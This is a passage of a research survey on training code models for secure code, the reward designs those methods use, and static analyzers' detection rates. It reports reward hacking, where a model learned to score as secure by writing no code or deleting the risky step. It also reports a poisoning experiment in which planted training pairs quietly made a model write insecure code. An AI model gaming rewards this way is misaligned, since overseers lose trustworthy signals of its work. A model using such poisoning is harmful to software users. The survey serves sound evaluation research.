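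Many such searches end at Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Ryan and colleagues cite several studies indicating that relying on it can lead to insecure code. These studies include Acar and colleagues' *You Get Where You're Looking For* (2016), on how a programmer's sources of information affect security, and Fischer and colleagues' *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017), on code copied into Android apps. Based on interviews and observation, other researchers have recommended the site for learning about security. Both views could be right, since one page can contain a bad snippet and a good explanation of why it is bad, and a programmer in a hurry is more likely to copy the snippet than to read the explanation.

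Formal education can have the same problem. Ryan and colleagues cite research showing that university lecturers routinely use insecure functions in their example code, and that many teachers want to update their material but don't have time. A student can therefore learn a rule in a security course and then copy code that breaks it from another course.

Examples also spread good habits, as they did for the Bonn students who copied their password code. So a course might achieve more by giving people safe code to copy than by explaining the principle again. This applies even more to models, because their pretraining consists largely of examples.

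### Forgetting, turnover and deadlines

Lessons fade if nothing in daily work reinforces them. Ryan and colleagues describe a study of a one-off training and consultancy event after which enthusiasm for security gradually disappeared, partly because the organisation wasn't set up to sustain it. In another company, developers at first found it hard to apply their formal training, but their practice improved through daily discussion of security. A model doesn't forget in this way, because its weights stay the same between tasks. A habit established in training will still be there a year later unless further training on other material weakens it, so the model's developers have to keep testing for it.

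Staff turnover is a second way companies lose the benefit of training. When a trained programmer leaves, the company has to train a replacement, who is also new to the code. Votipka and colleagues cite earlier research on two large open-source projects that linked vulnerabilities to programmers who were new to the code. Coding agents can have a similar problem, since they may begin each session knowing only what the project's files and instructions contain. Switching to a new model is also a kind of turnover, because the new model may not have the old one's habits.

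Deadlines make it harder for programmers to attend training and to apply it. At least five of the surveyed developers couldn't or didn't attend the training they were offered, one of them "due to project pressures". Those who do attend go back to jobs where companies usually reward speed and functionality, as a security executive complained to Dark Reading. Training that rewards only working code pushes a model towards the same priorities, even without a deadline. The programmer using the model may also have a deadline and accept the first version that runs.

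People have to learn one at a time, and of all the limits on human training, this one applies least to models. Each of Denim Group's 600 developers had to take the course, and each learned something slightly different. Mentoring is even harder to provide on a large scale, since developers often outnumber a company's security auditors by more than a hundred to one. Fine-tuning changes one set of weights, and everyone who uses the updated model gets the result. Mistakes spread just as widely, so an unsafe function that a model learns can appear in the code of every company that uses the model, whereas one taught by a lecturer reaches a single class.

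## Training data and fine-tuning for secure code

Pretraining rewards a code model for predicting public code, including its flaws, so the model closely copies the mix of safe and unsafe practices in that code.

In pretraining, the model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, symbols or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss:

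loss = −Σ log P(token | all earlier tokens)

This loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token follows in the data. Suppose 30 percent of the public programs that resemble `find_item` use a placeholder, and the other 70 percent glue the user's text into the query. If the model gives the placeholder a probability of p, its average loss at that point is

−0.3 log p − 0.7 log(1 − p)

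which is smallest at p = 0.3. A model that nearly always wrote the safe version would have a higher loss, and more pretraining on the same data would pull it back towards 30 percent. The percentages are invented, but the argument holds for any mixture of safe and unsafe code.

Fine-tuning a model on general requests and good answers, without focusing on security, makes its code slightly more secure. In *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, He, Vero and colleagues (2024) gave six open models 60 tasks that each invite a particular security flaw. The pretrained models wrote secure programs 55.5 to 67.1 percent of the time, depending on the model. This kind of fine-tuning raised each model's rate by 3 to 10 percentage points.

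Rewarding code that passes tests adds no pressure for security. In a common form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, the model writes several programs for the same task, and each program's effect on the weights depends on how it compares with the others:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely. Ordinary tests give both versions of `find_item` the same reward, so their advantages are equal. If every program in the group passes, the model learns nothing from the task. *Usability as a Weapon* (2026) argues more broadly that optimisation of code models usually stresses what users can see, such as function, simplicity and efficiency, and that this can favour shortcuts that drop safeguards. Sometimes the tests even reward insecure code. For example, a model rewarded for passing BaxBench's functional tests would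 learn to write code that accepts the password `pass1`.

### Cleaning the data, and tampering with it

Developers could remove insecure code before training, but they would first have to identify it. A search for security fixes by He and colleagues suggests how hard this is. They started with 145 million saved changes from public GitHub projects. A keyword search reduced these to about 150,000, but the static analyzer CodeQL could process only about 25,000 of the projects involved, mostly because the others depended on libraries it couldn't find. It confirmed 1,211 fixes, and the team kept 465 after balancing the kinds of flaw. Running the same analyzer over a whole pretraining collection would probably leave much of the code unchecked.

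Careless labeling also makes training data less effective. *Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023) found that one existing dataset listed a change as a fix for a file-path vulnerability because its description contained the words "path" and "fix". The change had only renamed a directory. He and Vechev inspected the available fixes by hand and kept 803 pairs of programs, each showing the code before and after a fix. Models trained on these pairs wrote code that was more secure and worked better than code from models trained on about 19 times as many unchecked pairs.

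Developers can also rewrite existing code or generate new examples. For *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) needed vulnerable Python programs as a basis for training tasks, so they had a model translate about 58,000 snippets from datasets in other languages. An analyzer confirmed a flaw in only 3 percent of the translations. Python prevents many of the memory errors common in C, so some flaws probably disappeared in translation, and the analyzer may have missed others. Asking a model to write programs that broke a particular security rule worked better, with confirmed flaws in 13 percent of about 19,000 programs.

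An attacker could use the same techniques to make a model less secure. He and Vechev cite earlier attacks in which planted training examples made small code-completion models more likely to suggest insecure encryption settings. In their own experiment, where they controlled the training, they needed only the same 803 pairs, now favouring the vulnerable versions, to cut one model's share of secure programs from 59.1 to 36.8 percent. The model was still almost as good at ordinary programming problems, so its users would have had little reason to notice. An attacker who can only publish code and hope that a developer collects it has a harder job, because a pretraining collection also contains a huge number of ordinary examples. He and Vechev didn't estimate how many planted files that would take. They also didn't test the model's conduct outside programming, which training on insecure code can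 affect.

### Learning from vulnerable and fixed code

SVEN, a method by He and Vechev, was an early attempt to train a model specifically for secure code. It trains a prefix without changing the model's weights. This prefix is a short sequence of numbers that the model processes before the user's request and that influences everything it writes. The prefix adds about 0.1 percent to the model's size. SVEN trains one prefix for secure code and another for vulnerable code, and a user who wants secure code uses only the first.

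One training pair contains a function that turns a visitor's text into part of a web page. The fixed version passes the text through `markupsafe.escape`, which makes any script in it harmless, and the rest of the function stays the same. He and Vechev reasoned that only the changed code decides whether the program is secure, so they trained on changed and unchanged code differently:

L = L_LM + w_CT × L_CT + w_KL × L_KL

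The first term trains each prefix to predict the changed code in its own kind of program, secure or vulnerable, so the secure prefix makes the model more likely to generate the call to `markupsafe.escape`. The second compares the two prefixes and trains the secure one to give that call a higher probability than the vulnerable one does. The third preserves the model's programming ability by penalising any difference between its predictions with and without the prefix, and applies only to unchanged code. The weights w_CT and w_KL set the balance between the three terms.

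With the secure prefix, the share of secure programs from a model called CodeGen, with 2.7 billion parameters, rose from 59.1 to 92.3 percent.

He and colleagues' later method, SafeCoder, changes the weights themselves and mixes the security examples with ordinary fine-tuning. One of its pairs creates a key for RSA encryption. The vulnerable version uses 1,024 bits, which is too short, and the fixed version uses 2,048. SafeCoder compares the two programs, marks the tokens that differ, and applies a separate loss to each version:

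L_sec = −Σ log P(marked token in the fixed version)

L_vul = −Σ log(1 − P(marked token in the vulnerable version))

Suppose the model gives `1024` a probability of 0.6 and `2048` a probability of 0.4. The first loss, which trains the model to write `2048`, and the second, which trains it to avoid `1024`, are then both −log 0.4, or about 0.92. If training moves the probabilities to 0.1 and 0.9, each loss falls to about 0.11.

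SafeCoder raised the share of secure programs to about 90 percent for all six models. Limiting the losses to marked tokens and training on vulnerable examples both helped. With the smallest model, StarCoder-1B, 92.1 percent of programs were secure under the full method, 87.0 percent without the loss on vulnerable code, and 79.9 percent when the losses covered every token. The benefit from vulnerable examples is a reason to keep some insecure code in the training data, since a model can learn from it if it is correctly labeled.

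He and colleagues described the result as security "for free", because the models scored only about 1 to 3 points lower on the HumanEval programming problems than after ordinary fine-tuning. But they measured programming ability and security on different tasks. For both SVEN and SafeCoder, the researchers also excluded programs that didn't compile or parse before calculating the security rate, and they never checked whether the secure programs did what the task asked.

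### Security gained by deleting code

Later tests on the same programs gave much worse results. *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (2024) describes a re-test of SVEN on 33 tasks involving the flaws it was trained on. On one cross-site scripting task, every program produced with SVEN's prefix was secure by the original measure, compared with 22.8 percent without the prefix. But only 4 percent both worked and were secure, compared with 18 percent without the prefix. On 11 of the 33 tasks, the share of programs that both worked and were secure fell even though the share that were secure rose or stayed the same. The largest fall was on an SQL injection task.

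*A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) tested SVEN and SafeCoder on two collections of more than 1,100 Python tasks each. A program was counted as good only if it passed its tests and none of three static analyzers found a flaw. By that standard, both methods made the models worse on the first collection, and neither helped much on the second. On the first, SVEN broke 59 percent of the secure, working programs that the model DeepSeek-Coder had written without it, and SafeCoder broke 28 percent.

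The team then read the cases in which a vulnerable but working program had become "secure" but stopped working. In 75 percent of SVEN's 69 cases and 60 percent of SafeCoder's 20, the vulnerable code was gone. A few of SVEN's programs were meaningless text, such as the word "task" repeated. In another quarter of SafeCoder's cases, the new code still had a vulnerability that the analyzers missed.

The original tests of SVEN and SafeCoder relied on CodeQL to detect vulnerabilities. In a study by Dai and colleagues, CodeQL passed nearly every program, including those from models that had not been trained to write secure code. When the researchers checked a sample of SVEN's output by hand, they found 21 vulnerable programs, of which CodeQL had detected 2.

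*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger gap on 67 Python tasks. About 65 percent of the programs from each method passed CodeQL's checks, but only 6 percent of SVEN's and 3 percent of SafeCoder's passed tests for both function and security. These low rates call for caution because a supposedly stricter count in the same paper gives higher ones, 7 and 10 percent, and both sets of figures can't be right. The paper also gives no results for the models before security training, which were small and old and may have failed most of the tasks anyway.

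SVEN is designed to protect unchanged code, but models trained with it can still delete things. One likely reason is that neither method ran the programs during training. SVEN's third term preserves the model's token predictions in the training examples, but it doesn't measure whether a whole program still works correctly on a new task. A model that learns to avoid the usual dangerous step without learning a safe alternative may leave the step out.

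### Preferring one answer to another

Preference training shows a model two answers to the same request and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. *ProSec* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2024) takes both answers from the model's own code. Another language model rewrites ordinary programming requests so that the resulting code is likely to contain a particular flaw, such as by turning a text-processing task into one that displays a visitor's text on a web page. The model being trained writes several answers, and a static analyzer picks out the vulnerable ones. The same model then receives its vulnerable code with an explanation of the flaw and tries to fix it. If the analyzer finds no flaw in the new version, the two programs become a training pair.

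The training uses a loss called SimPO:

loss = −log σ(b × (S − I) − m)

S is the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to the secure program, and I is the same average for the insecure one. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, b sets how strongly differences between S and I count, and m is the margin by which the secure program should score higher. Averaging per token matters because a fix often makes a program longer, and a longer program nearly always has a lower total probability.

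ProSec teaches a model little beyond a security norm, which is to write secure code without being asked. It trains on pairs of insecure and secure code, and the model could already write the secure version in every pair once someone pointed out the flaw. The method can't teach a defence that the model is unable to produce even with an explanation.

A model trained only on these pairs can apply security fixes where they aren't needed. If the fixed programs often clean their input before displaying it, for example, the model may start cleaning text in programs that only print to the screen. Xu and colleagues therefore added pairs in which the request is ordinary and the ordinary answer is preferred over the security-conscious one. The table compares the untrained model with models trained on progressively more of these counterexamples.

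| Share of counterexamples used | Vulnerable programs | Score on ordinary programming |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 40.8% | 42.8% |
| 10% | 5.9% | 15.3% |
| 30% | 27.5% | 42.1% |
| 70% | 25.6% | 45.1% |

With 10 percent of the counterexamples, the model almost never wrote vulnerable code, but it had lost most of its ability to program.

In the full test, ProSec reduced the share of vulnerable programs from 50.6 to 33.5 percent for one model and from 52.0 to 26.0 percent for another, and scores on ordinary programming rose slightly. A model without ProSec training reached a similar rate only when Xu and colleagues let it revise its code up to five times using an analyzer's feedback. But they seem to have used the same analyzer to select the training pairs and to score the test, and they again measured security and function on separate tasks.

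DiSCo, another preference method, uses localized preference optimization, which focuses the comparison on the security-relevant parts of a program. In *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, Quan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own method on three models. On CodeLMSec, a benchmark scored by CodeQL, DiSCo raised the share of secure programs by 3 to 27 points. On CWEval, which runs the code, the share of C and C++ programs that were both working and secure fell by 4 to 6 points for all three models. A rival's test may not show a method at its best, but SVEN and SafeCoder followed the same pattern.

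### How an empty program can earn a reward

Reinforcement learning ought to help here, because the reward can depend on running the program. The simplest way to reward both function and security is to add them together:

R = αR_func + βR_sec

R_func measures how well the program works, R_sec measures how free it is of security flaws, and α and β are their weights. In this example, both scores run from 0 to 1 and both weights are 0.5. The last column below shows a different rule, in which security counts only if the program passes its functional tests.

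| Program | R_func | R_sec | R, simple sum | R, security counted only if tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works, no flaw | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Works, has a flaw | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Broken, has a flaw | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a program's score is the simple sum of its test score and its security score, a program that does nothing and has no security flaws scores the same as a working program with a flaw. Counting the security score only when the tests pass removes this tie.

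The tie matters most when tasks are hard. If p is the chance that an attempt works and v is the chance that it contains a flaw, an attempt earns 0.5p + 0.5(1 − v) on average, while doing nothing earns 0.5. Trying therefore earns more only if p is greater than v. A model that solves 20 percent of its tasks and leaves a flaw in 40 percent of its attempts averages 0.4 by trying, so the reward pushes it towards writing nothing.

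The stricter rule has a drawback too. If none of a model's programs passes, they all score zero and the model has nothing to learn from. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, ran into this problem with a set of competitive-programming tasks on which three open models passed all the tests between 1.3 and 14.3 percent of the time. Many programs failed for small reasons, such as calculating an answer and never printing it. Sijwali and Saha therefore gave partial credit for function:

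| Stage the program reaches | R_func |
|---|---|
| Not valid Python | 0 |
| Valid Python | 0.2 |
| Runs without an error | 0.4 |
| Prints something | 0.6 |
| Passes k of T tests | 0.6 + 0.4 × k/T |

α is 0.6 and β is 0.4, which favours function and would break the tie in the first table if there were no partial credit. But because a program gets a function score of 0.4 for running, one that runs and does nothing earns 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.64, while one that passes every test but gets the lowest security score earns 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60.

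SecureCodeRL's pilot illustrates the danger well. Sijwali and Saha compared four versions of a small model on 20 tasks and checked the generated programs with Bandit, a static analyzer for Python.

| Version | Valid Python | Passed at least one test | Clean under Bandit | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 45% | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |
| First reinforcement learning run | 15% | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |
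| Separate run | 25% | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |
| First run, continued with partial credit | 60% | 5% | 100% | 0.41 |

Bandit flagged no security issues in any program, including the many that weren't valid Python. Only one of the 20 tasks (5 percent) had a program that passed at least one test. A perfect security score adds 0.40 to the reward, so security accounts for essentially all of the reported averages. The fine-tuned model wrote valid Python three times as often as the first reinforcement learning version, but their mean rewards were the same.

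Sijwali and Saha present the pilot as a test of their system and conclude only that partial credit may help a model learn to pass tests. They note that Bandit found no flaws in any version, so the results give no evidence about whether the security reward works.

### Rewards that discourage empty code

Liu and colleagues saw a model exploit this kind of reward in practice. Their method, PurpCode, has two stages. In the first, the model learns to go through relevant security rules before it answers. Asked to load a YAML file, for example, it should identify the danger of unchecked input and choose `yaml.safe_load` over `yaml.load`. The team fine-tunes the model on examples of such reasoning that led to good answers. The second stage is reinforcement learning on about 143,000 prompts, a little over half of which concern code security. Amazon's analyzer CodeGuru checks the answers to the code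 security prompts. On other prompts, the model earns rewards for passing functional tests, answering security questions, or refusing to help with attacks.

Liu and colleagues first gave the full reward to any answer without a detected flaw, and the model learned that it could always earn this reward by writing no code. They then gave the full reward of 1 only to answers containing secure code, and 0.8 to refusals without code, because a model should refuse some requests. This still leaves an incentive to refuse whenever the chance of writing secure code is below 80 percent. In practice, the trained model did not become overcautious, as the share of harmless requests mentioning security that it answered with secure code rose from 83.9 to 97.3 percent. However, the security prompts have no functional tests, so only the separate programming prompts discourage code that is secure but useless.

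*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces SecCoderX, a method that replaces the analyzer with a second language model trained to recognise vulnerabilities. Analyzers are slow, often need a complete program, and have rules for only some flaws, whereas the reward model can check a single function for a specified flaw. Across four sets of labelled code, the reward model caught 81 percent of the vulnerable programs, but about 40 percent of the programs it flagged were not vulnerable.

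SecCoderX doesn't run functional tests in training either. It compares each new program with the one the model wrote before the training, on the assumption that a secure version should look similar. The reward is

r = r_fmt + r_vul + r_len + r_vul × r_len × (1 + r_ast)

Here r_fmt is 1 for correctly formatted code, and r_vul is 2 if the reward model finds no vulnerability and 0 otherwise. The length score, r_len, is 1 if the program is similar in length to the original, and −2 if it is less than half or more than one and a half times as long. The last part, r_ast, measures how similar the two programs are in structure, from 0 to 1.

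A secure program of similar length with a structural similarity of 0.9 earns 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 × 1 × 1.9 = 7.8. An insecure copy of the original earns 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2, and an empty program earns 1 + 2 − 2 − 4 = −3. Multiplying the security and length scores has much the same effect as counting security only when the tests pass. A small change can still break a program without affecting its length or structure much, and the reward wouldn't reflect the failure.

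Experiments that removed parts of the reward suggest there is still some tension between security and function. Removing the vulnerability reward lowered the share of secure programs by 6 points and raised the function score by 3.4. Removing the comparison of structure lowered the function score by 5.6 points, but slightly more code was secure and the combined score rose by half a point.

Quan and colleagues addressed a different problem, that a single score for a whole program doesn't tell the model which part earned it. A secure version of `find_item` differs from the vulnerable one in only a few tokens, and one reward for the program treats those tokens the same as the function's name. In their method, SRCode, a teacher model reads each program and marks the tokens that make it secure. The reward for each token is

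r = r_orig + r⁺ + r⁻

The first term comes from an ordinary reward model. The second is a fixed bonus for each token the teacher marked, and the third is a penalty, spread evenly over the program, if the teacher finds a vulnerability. In `find_item`, the bonus would go to the placeholders and the separate list of values. A bonus per token might encourage a model to add unnecessary defences, and both the bonus and the penalty depend on the teacher being right.

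With the full method, the rate at which Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote code that was both working and secure on CWEval's C and C++ tasks rose from 28.9 to 38.5 percent. The same training without token-level rewards reached 30.8 percent, slightly below fine-tuning alone (32.7 percent).

### New flaws, new languages and tests that run the code

A model that has learned a general security norm should write safer code even when a task involves a flaw its training didn't cover. SafeCoder mostly failed this test. The table shows He and colleagues' results for flaws missing from SafeCoder's training data.

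| Model | Secure programs, ordinary fine-tuning | Secure programs, SafeCoder | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 57.7% | 67.4% | +9.7 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 49.3% | 50.4% | +1.1 |
| Phi-2 | 63.3% | 62.8% | −0.5 |
| StarCoder-1B | 61.4% | 57.4% | −4.0 |

Of the four models, only Mistral improved much on flaws that SafeCoder had not trained on, whereas all four gained between 21 and 29 points on flaws it had. They had apparently learned particular fixes. PurpCode addressed this by training on examples of 90 kinds of flaw, compared with SafeCoder's 25. Broader coverage makes it less important for models to apply what they learn to new kinds of flaw, but it doesn't show that they can.

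Lessons seem to carry over better between programming languages. PurpCode's security training used only Python, yet its code became more secure in every language Liu and colleagues tested, including C, Java, PHP and Rust. This result is less convincing because CodeGuru both supplied the reward and scored the test. SRCode's experiments centred on C and C++, but its rate of producing code that was both working and secure also rose on CWEval's Python tasks, from 45.0 to 54.2 percent.

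Tests that run the program matter most to a programmer who wants usable code. Three of the teams used CWEval to compare their methods with others. The scores in the last three rows include partial credit for passing some of the functional tests, so they aren't directly comparable with the rest.

| Method | Model and languages | Before | After | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeCoder | Qwen2.5-14B, Python | 48.0% | 20.0% | Liu and colleagues |
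| ProSec | Qwen2.5-14B, Python | 48.0% | 56.0% | Liu and colleagues |
| PurpCode | Qwen2.5-14B, Python | 48.0% | 52.0% | Liu and colleagues |
| SafeCoder | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, C and C++ | 28.9% | 19.2% | Quan and colleagues |
| DiSCo | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, C and C++ | 28.9% | 23.1% | Quan and colleagues |
| SRCode | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, C and C++ | 28.9% | 38.5% | Quan and colleagues |
| SafeCoder | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, five languages | 32.9% | 16.0% | Wu, Du and colleagues |
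| ProSec | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, five languages | 32.9% | 25.0% | Wu, Du and colleagues |
| SecCoderX | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, five languages | 32.9% | 34.3% | Wu, Du and colleagues |

Every team found an improvement from its own method. A method improved a model in another team's test only once, when ProSec did better than PurpCode in the PurpCode team's test. But ProSec made a smaller model worse in the SecCoderX comparison, for which the SecCoderX team had to reproduce ProSec's training itself.

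The gains are small in absolute terms. The Python scores in the first three rows are all multiples of 4 percent, which suggests 25 tasks, so PurpCode probably solved just one more. SRCode's scores are consistent with a rise from 15 to 20 out of 52 tasks. Either gain could be due to chance. On CodeLMSec, which relies on an analyzer, PurpCode raised the same model's score from 39.6 to 98.4 percent. SafeCoder reached 97.9 percent on that benchmark, but on CWEval it lost more than half of its programs that were both working and secure. A very high analyzer score is therefore weak evidence that the code is usable.

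These comparisons probably understate how well SafeCoder works. Its developers, He and colleagues, designed it to be part of a model's first fine-tuning and said that it didn't handle models that had already been through that stage, as the Qwen models had. In Liu and colleagues' test, the SafeCoder version answered only 26 percent of a set of harmless requests, down from 90 percent, and its HumanEval+ score fell from 79.9 to 48.8 percent, which looks like general damage to the model. In the SecCoderX team's tests with the older CodeLlama, SafeCoder improved ordinary programming, but the combined score for function and security on CWEval still fell from 19.0 to 15.6 percent. Using SafeCoder on the wrong kind of model therefore doesn't fully explain the trade-off between security and function.

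The reinforcement learning methods have mostly improved security without sacrificing function. Averaged over two security benchmarks, SecCoderX raised its three models' combined scores by 2.0 to 3.5 points, while their function scores changed by less than 2.5 points in either direction. PurpCode and SRCode also left ordinary programming about as good as before. This is an improvement over methods that deleted code, but the gain in usable, secure programs is much smaller than the gain in headline security rates.

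### What the laboratories disclose

All of these methods come from published research on fairly small models, with at most 32 billion parameters. Company statements about leading models' safety training are a poor guide to how secure those models' code is. In 2025, Liu and colleagues described Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini as trained with an emphasis on safety, and noted that Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 had no documented safety training. Yet when all the models were given the same general safety instructions, both Qwen3 models wrote a larger share of secure code than Sonnet 4 and o4-mini on two analyzer-scored benchmarks. Sonnet 4 and o4-mini did better on prompts that people had designed to provoke insecure code. Safety training often focuses on refusing harmful requests, which is a different skill from writing a secure database query for a legitimate user.

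GitHub announced in February 2023 that Copilot would block some insecure suggestions. According to He and Vechev, the system covered SQL injection, unsafe file paths and passwords written into code, and GitHub described it briefly in a blog post without an evaluation. The system appeared to filter the model's output, so the announcement contained no information about how the model was trained.

To show that security training made a model's code more secure, a laboratory would need to publish how often the same model writes code that both works and is secure, with and without that training. Such a comparison could settle what caused Claude Fable 5.1's large improvement on SusVibes.

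## Static analyzers as feedback to programmers and to models

Training changes the code a programmer or a model tends to write, but that code still needs checking. Checking it with a static analyzer takes little effort in either case, and the alerts identify what to reconsider. This feedback helps only if the alerts point to real vulnerabilities and the programmer or model responds to them sensibly.

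### Pattern matching and taint tracking

The functions below belong to the same website as `find_item`. `request.args` holds whatever the visitor sent, and `request.user` is the logged-in user.

```python
def search(db, request):
    return find_item(db, request.user, request.args["name"])

def list_items(db, request):
    column = request.args["sort"]
    if column not in ("name", "price"):
        column = "name"
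    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = ? ORDER BY "
                      + column, (request.user,)).fetchall()

def delete_item(db, request):
    db.execute("DELETE FROM items WHERE id = ?", (request.args["id"],))
```

The simplest analyzers match patterns. A rule might flag any call to `execute` whose argument joins strings with `+`. This rule misses the SQL injection in the first version of `find_item`, which joins the strings in one statement and calls `execute` in the next. Someone could add a rule for that arrangement, but there are many other ways to spread the same mistake over several lines.

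Taint tracking follows untrusted input through a program to a dangerous operation. The analyzer needs three lists: sources, where untrusted input enters (here `request.args`); sinks, where it could do harm (here the text of a database query); and sanitizers, which make a value safe. It marks every value from a source as tainted, along with anything built from that value, and raises an alert if a marked value reaches a sink without passing through a sanitizer. In `search`, it marks the visitor's input, follows it into `find_item`, marks `query`, and raises an alert at `execute`. It raises no alert for the parameterised version, because the visitor's input never becomes part of the query text.

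`list_items` produces a false alarm. Both methods flag the line because the visitor's text becomes part of the query, but the check above that line allows only two harmless words. The analyzer avoids the alert only if its rules treat that check as a sanitizer. The programmer can't clear the alert with a placeholder, the usual fix, because a placeholder can't represent a column name.

`delete_item` contains a flaw that both methods miss. It uses a placeholder, so no tainted text reaches the query, but it never checks who owns the item. Any visitor can delete other people's items by trying different item numbers. A general rule can't flag this, because another site might intend to let any visitor delete any item.

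Widely used analyzers mix these methods. Bandit matches patterns in Python code. Semgrep does the same for many languages and can also follow data within a file. CodeQL turns a whole program into a database and searches it for dangerous paths. Infer, which Facebook developed, summarizes how each function uses memory and reuses that summary wherever another function calls it. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) describes an Infer alert about the encryption library OpenSSL, in which a function several calls down could return an empty value that the program then used without checking. The path from cause to failure had 61 steps, so a pattern for a single line could not have matched it.

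To detect a flaw, an analyzer also needs a rule for it. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 security analyzers, found that together they can detect 161 CWEs and that most focus on a small set of well-known flaws, such as injection and memory errors.

False alarms in real projects have much the same causes as the one in `list_items`. Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements for Java*, ran CodeQL on 167 Java project versions with known vulnerabilities and read 500 false alarms from the ten noisiest rules. In 37 percent, CodeQL had missed a check or sanitizer. In 29 percent, the code ran in a harmless setting, such as a test, and in 28 percent the supposedly untrusted value came from someone the project already trusted. Log injection accounted for about 60 percent of these rules' alerts that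 were unrelated to the known vulnerabilities. Veracode uses a different analyzer, but this finding strengthens the suspicion that some of the log-injection failures in its tests are false alarms too.

### How many known vulnerabilities analyzers catch

Studies that plant artificial flaws in programs often report that analyzers find about 80 percent of them, but real vulnerabilities are harder to find. Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner (2022), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers*, ran six analyzers on 27 C and C++ programs containing 192 known vulnerabilities. The best analyzer, an unnamed commercial product, missed 47 to 80 percent, depending on what counted as detection. The best combinations of analyzers missed 30 to 69 percent, but flagged an additional 15 percent of all functions in the programs.

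Even these detection rates are probably too high, because an alert can point to the right function without describing the actual bug. Hassler, Görz and Lipp (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools*, ran five free analyzers on programs with 112 known bugs. When alerts were matched to bugs automatically, by function and kind of flaw, the analyzers were credited with finding 40. Two researchers then read the 424 alerts in the affected functions and judged whether each described the bug well enough for a reviewer to identify it. Only 35 did, and they covered 12 bugs. The 2022 study also matched alerts automatically, and more than half of its vulnerabilities came from the same collection.

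Analyzers do better on small programs written by models. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, had reviewers manually label 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o. Each program came from a task designed to provoke one kind of flaw. The reviewers looked only for that flaw and found it in 39 percent of the programs.

| Study | Analyzers | What counted as a detection | Detected |
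|---|---|---|---|
| Lipp and colleagues | Best of six | Any alert in an affected function | 53% |
| Lipp and colleagues | Best of six | Right class of flaw in every affected function | 20% |
| Hassler and colleagues | Five together | Similar flaw in the same function, matched automatically | 36% |
| Hassler and colleagues | Five together | Alert describes the bug, checked by hand | 11% |
| Firouzi and Ghafari | Semgrep | Agrees with the reviewers' label | 54% |
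| Firouzi and Ghafari | CodeQL | Agrees with the reviewers' label | 34% |

Analyzers that catch more vulnerabilities usually raise more false alarms. About half of Semgrep's alerts on the GPT-4o programs were wrong, compared with a third of CodeQL's. The five analyzers in the 2025 study raised about 44,000 alerts. Some of the unconfirmed alerts may point to real bugs, but no maintainer could read them all.

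*Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (Tang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) found that the number of alerts from static analyzers barely distinguished vulnerable code from fixed code. The study used 10,000 vulnerable and 10,000 fixed versions of C and C++ code, and counted only alerts in the files that each fix involved. If someone picked one vulnerable and one fixed version at random and guessed that the one with more alerts was vulnerable, tossing a coin for ties, they would be right between 49.5 and 52.6 percent of the time across seven versions and configurations of CodeQL, Infer and Semgrep. Newer versions of CodeQL detected more of the vulnerable code, but they raised almost as many extra alerts on the fixed code.

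This measure is a strict test of analyzers, because a fix often changes only a few lines and any alerts about the rest of the file remain. In one case from HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic, CodeQL warned about a possible numerical overflow both before and after the fix. The fix made the program reject an empty header, which had nothing to do with the line CodeQL flagged. Still, nothing in the warning would have led a programmer to the vulnerability.

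### When programmers act on alerts

Facebook at first ran its static analyzer Infer every night on its whole Android codebase. Engineers picked out 20 to 30 alerts and assigned each to a suitable developer, but the developers fixed almost none, according to *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*. The company then had Infer comment on each change during code review, usually within 15 to 20 minutes, and developers fixed more than 70 percent of the reported issues. When Facebook released Infer as open source, it reported a recent fix rate of around 80 percent. The nightly runs and code review used the same analysis and had the same false alarm rate, which the engineers believed was below 20 percent.

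Facebook's developers gave two explanations. A nightly report interrupts their current work and makes them recall other code, whereas during code review they are already thinking about the code. A nightly report can also reach the wrong person, because the code's author may have moved to another project or left the company.

The alerts may also have been more worth fixing. A nightly scan covers old code, and testing and use have already exposed most of the serious bugs there. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) calls this the "survivor effect". When Google surveyed its developers, they considered 74 percent of the problems flagged during compilation to be real, but only 21 percent of those found in code already in the codebase. Some of the increase at Facebook could therefore come from showing developers newer bugs rather than showing them bugs sooner.

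Google's earlier attempts show that moving alerts into code review isn't enough. In 2006 it began running FindBugs, an analyzer for Java, every night and listing the results on a page that few people used. In 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week on the warnings. They reviewed 3,954 and filed bug reports for 1,746, but fixed only 640, or 16 percent. Google then showed the warnings during code review, but developers lost confidence in the analyzer because of false alarms, and Google dropped it from code review in 2011.

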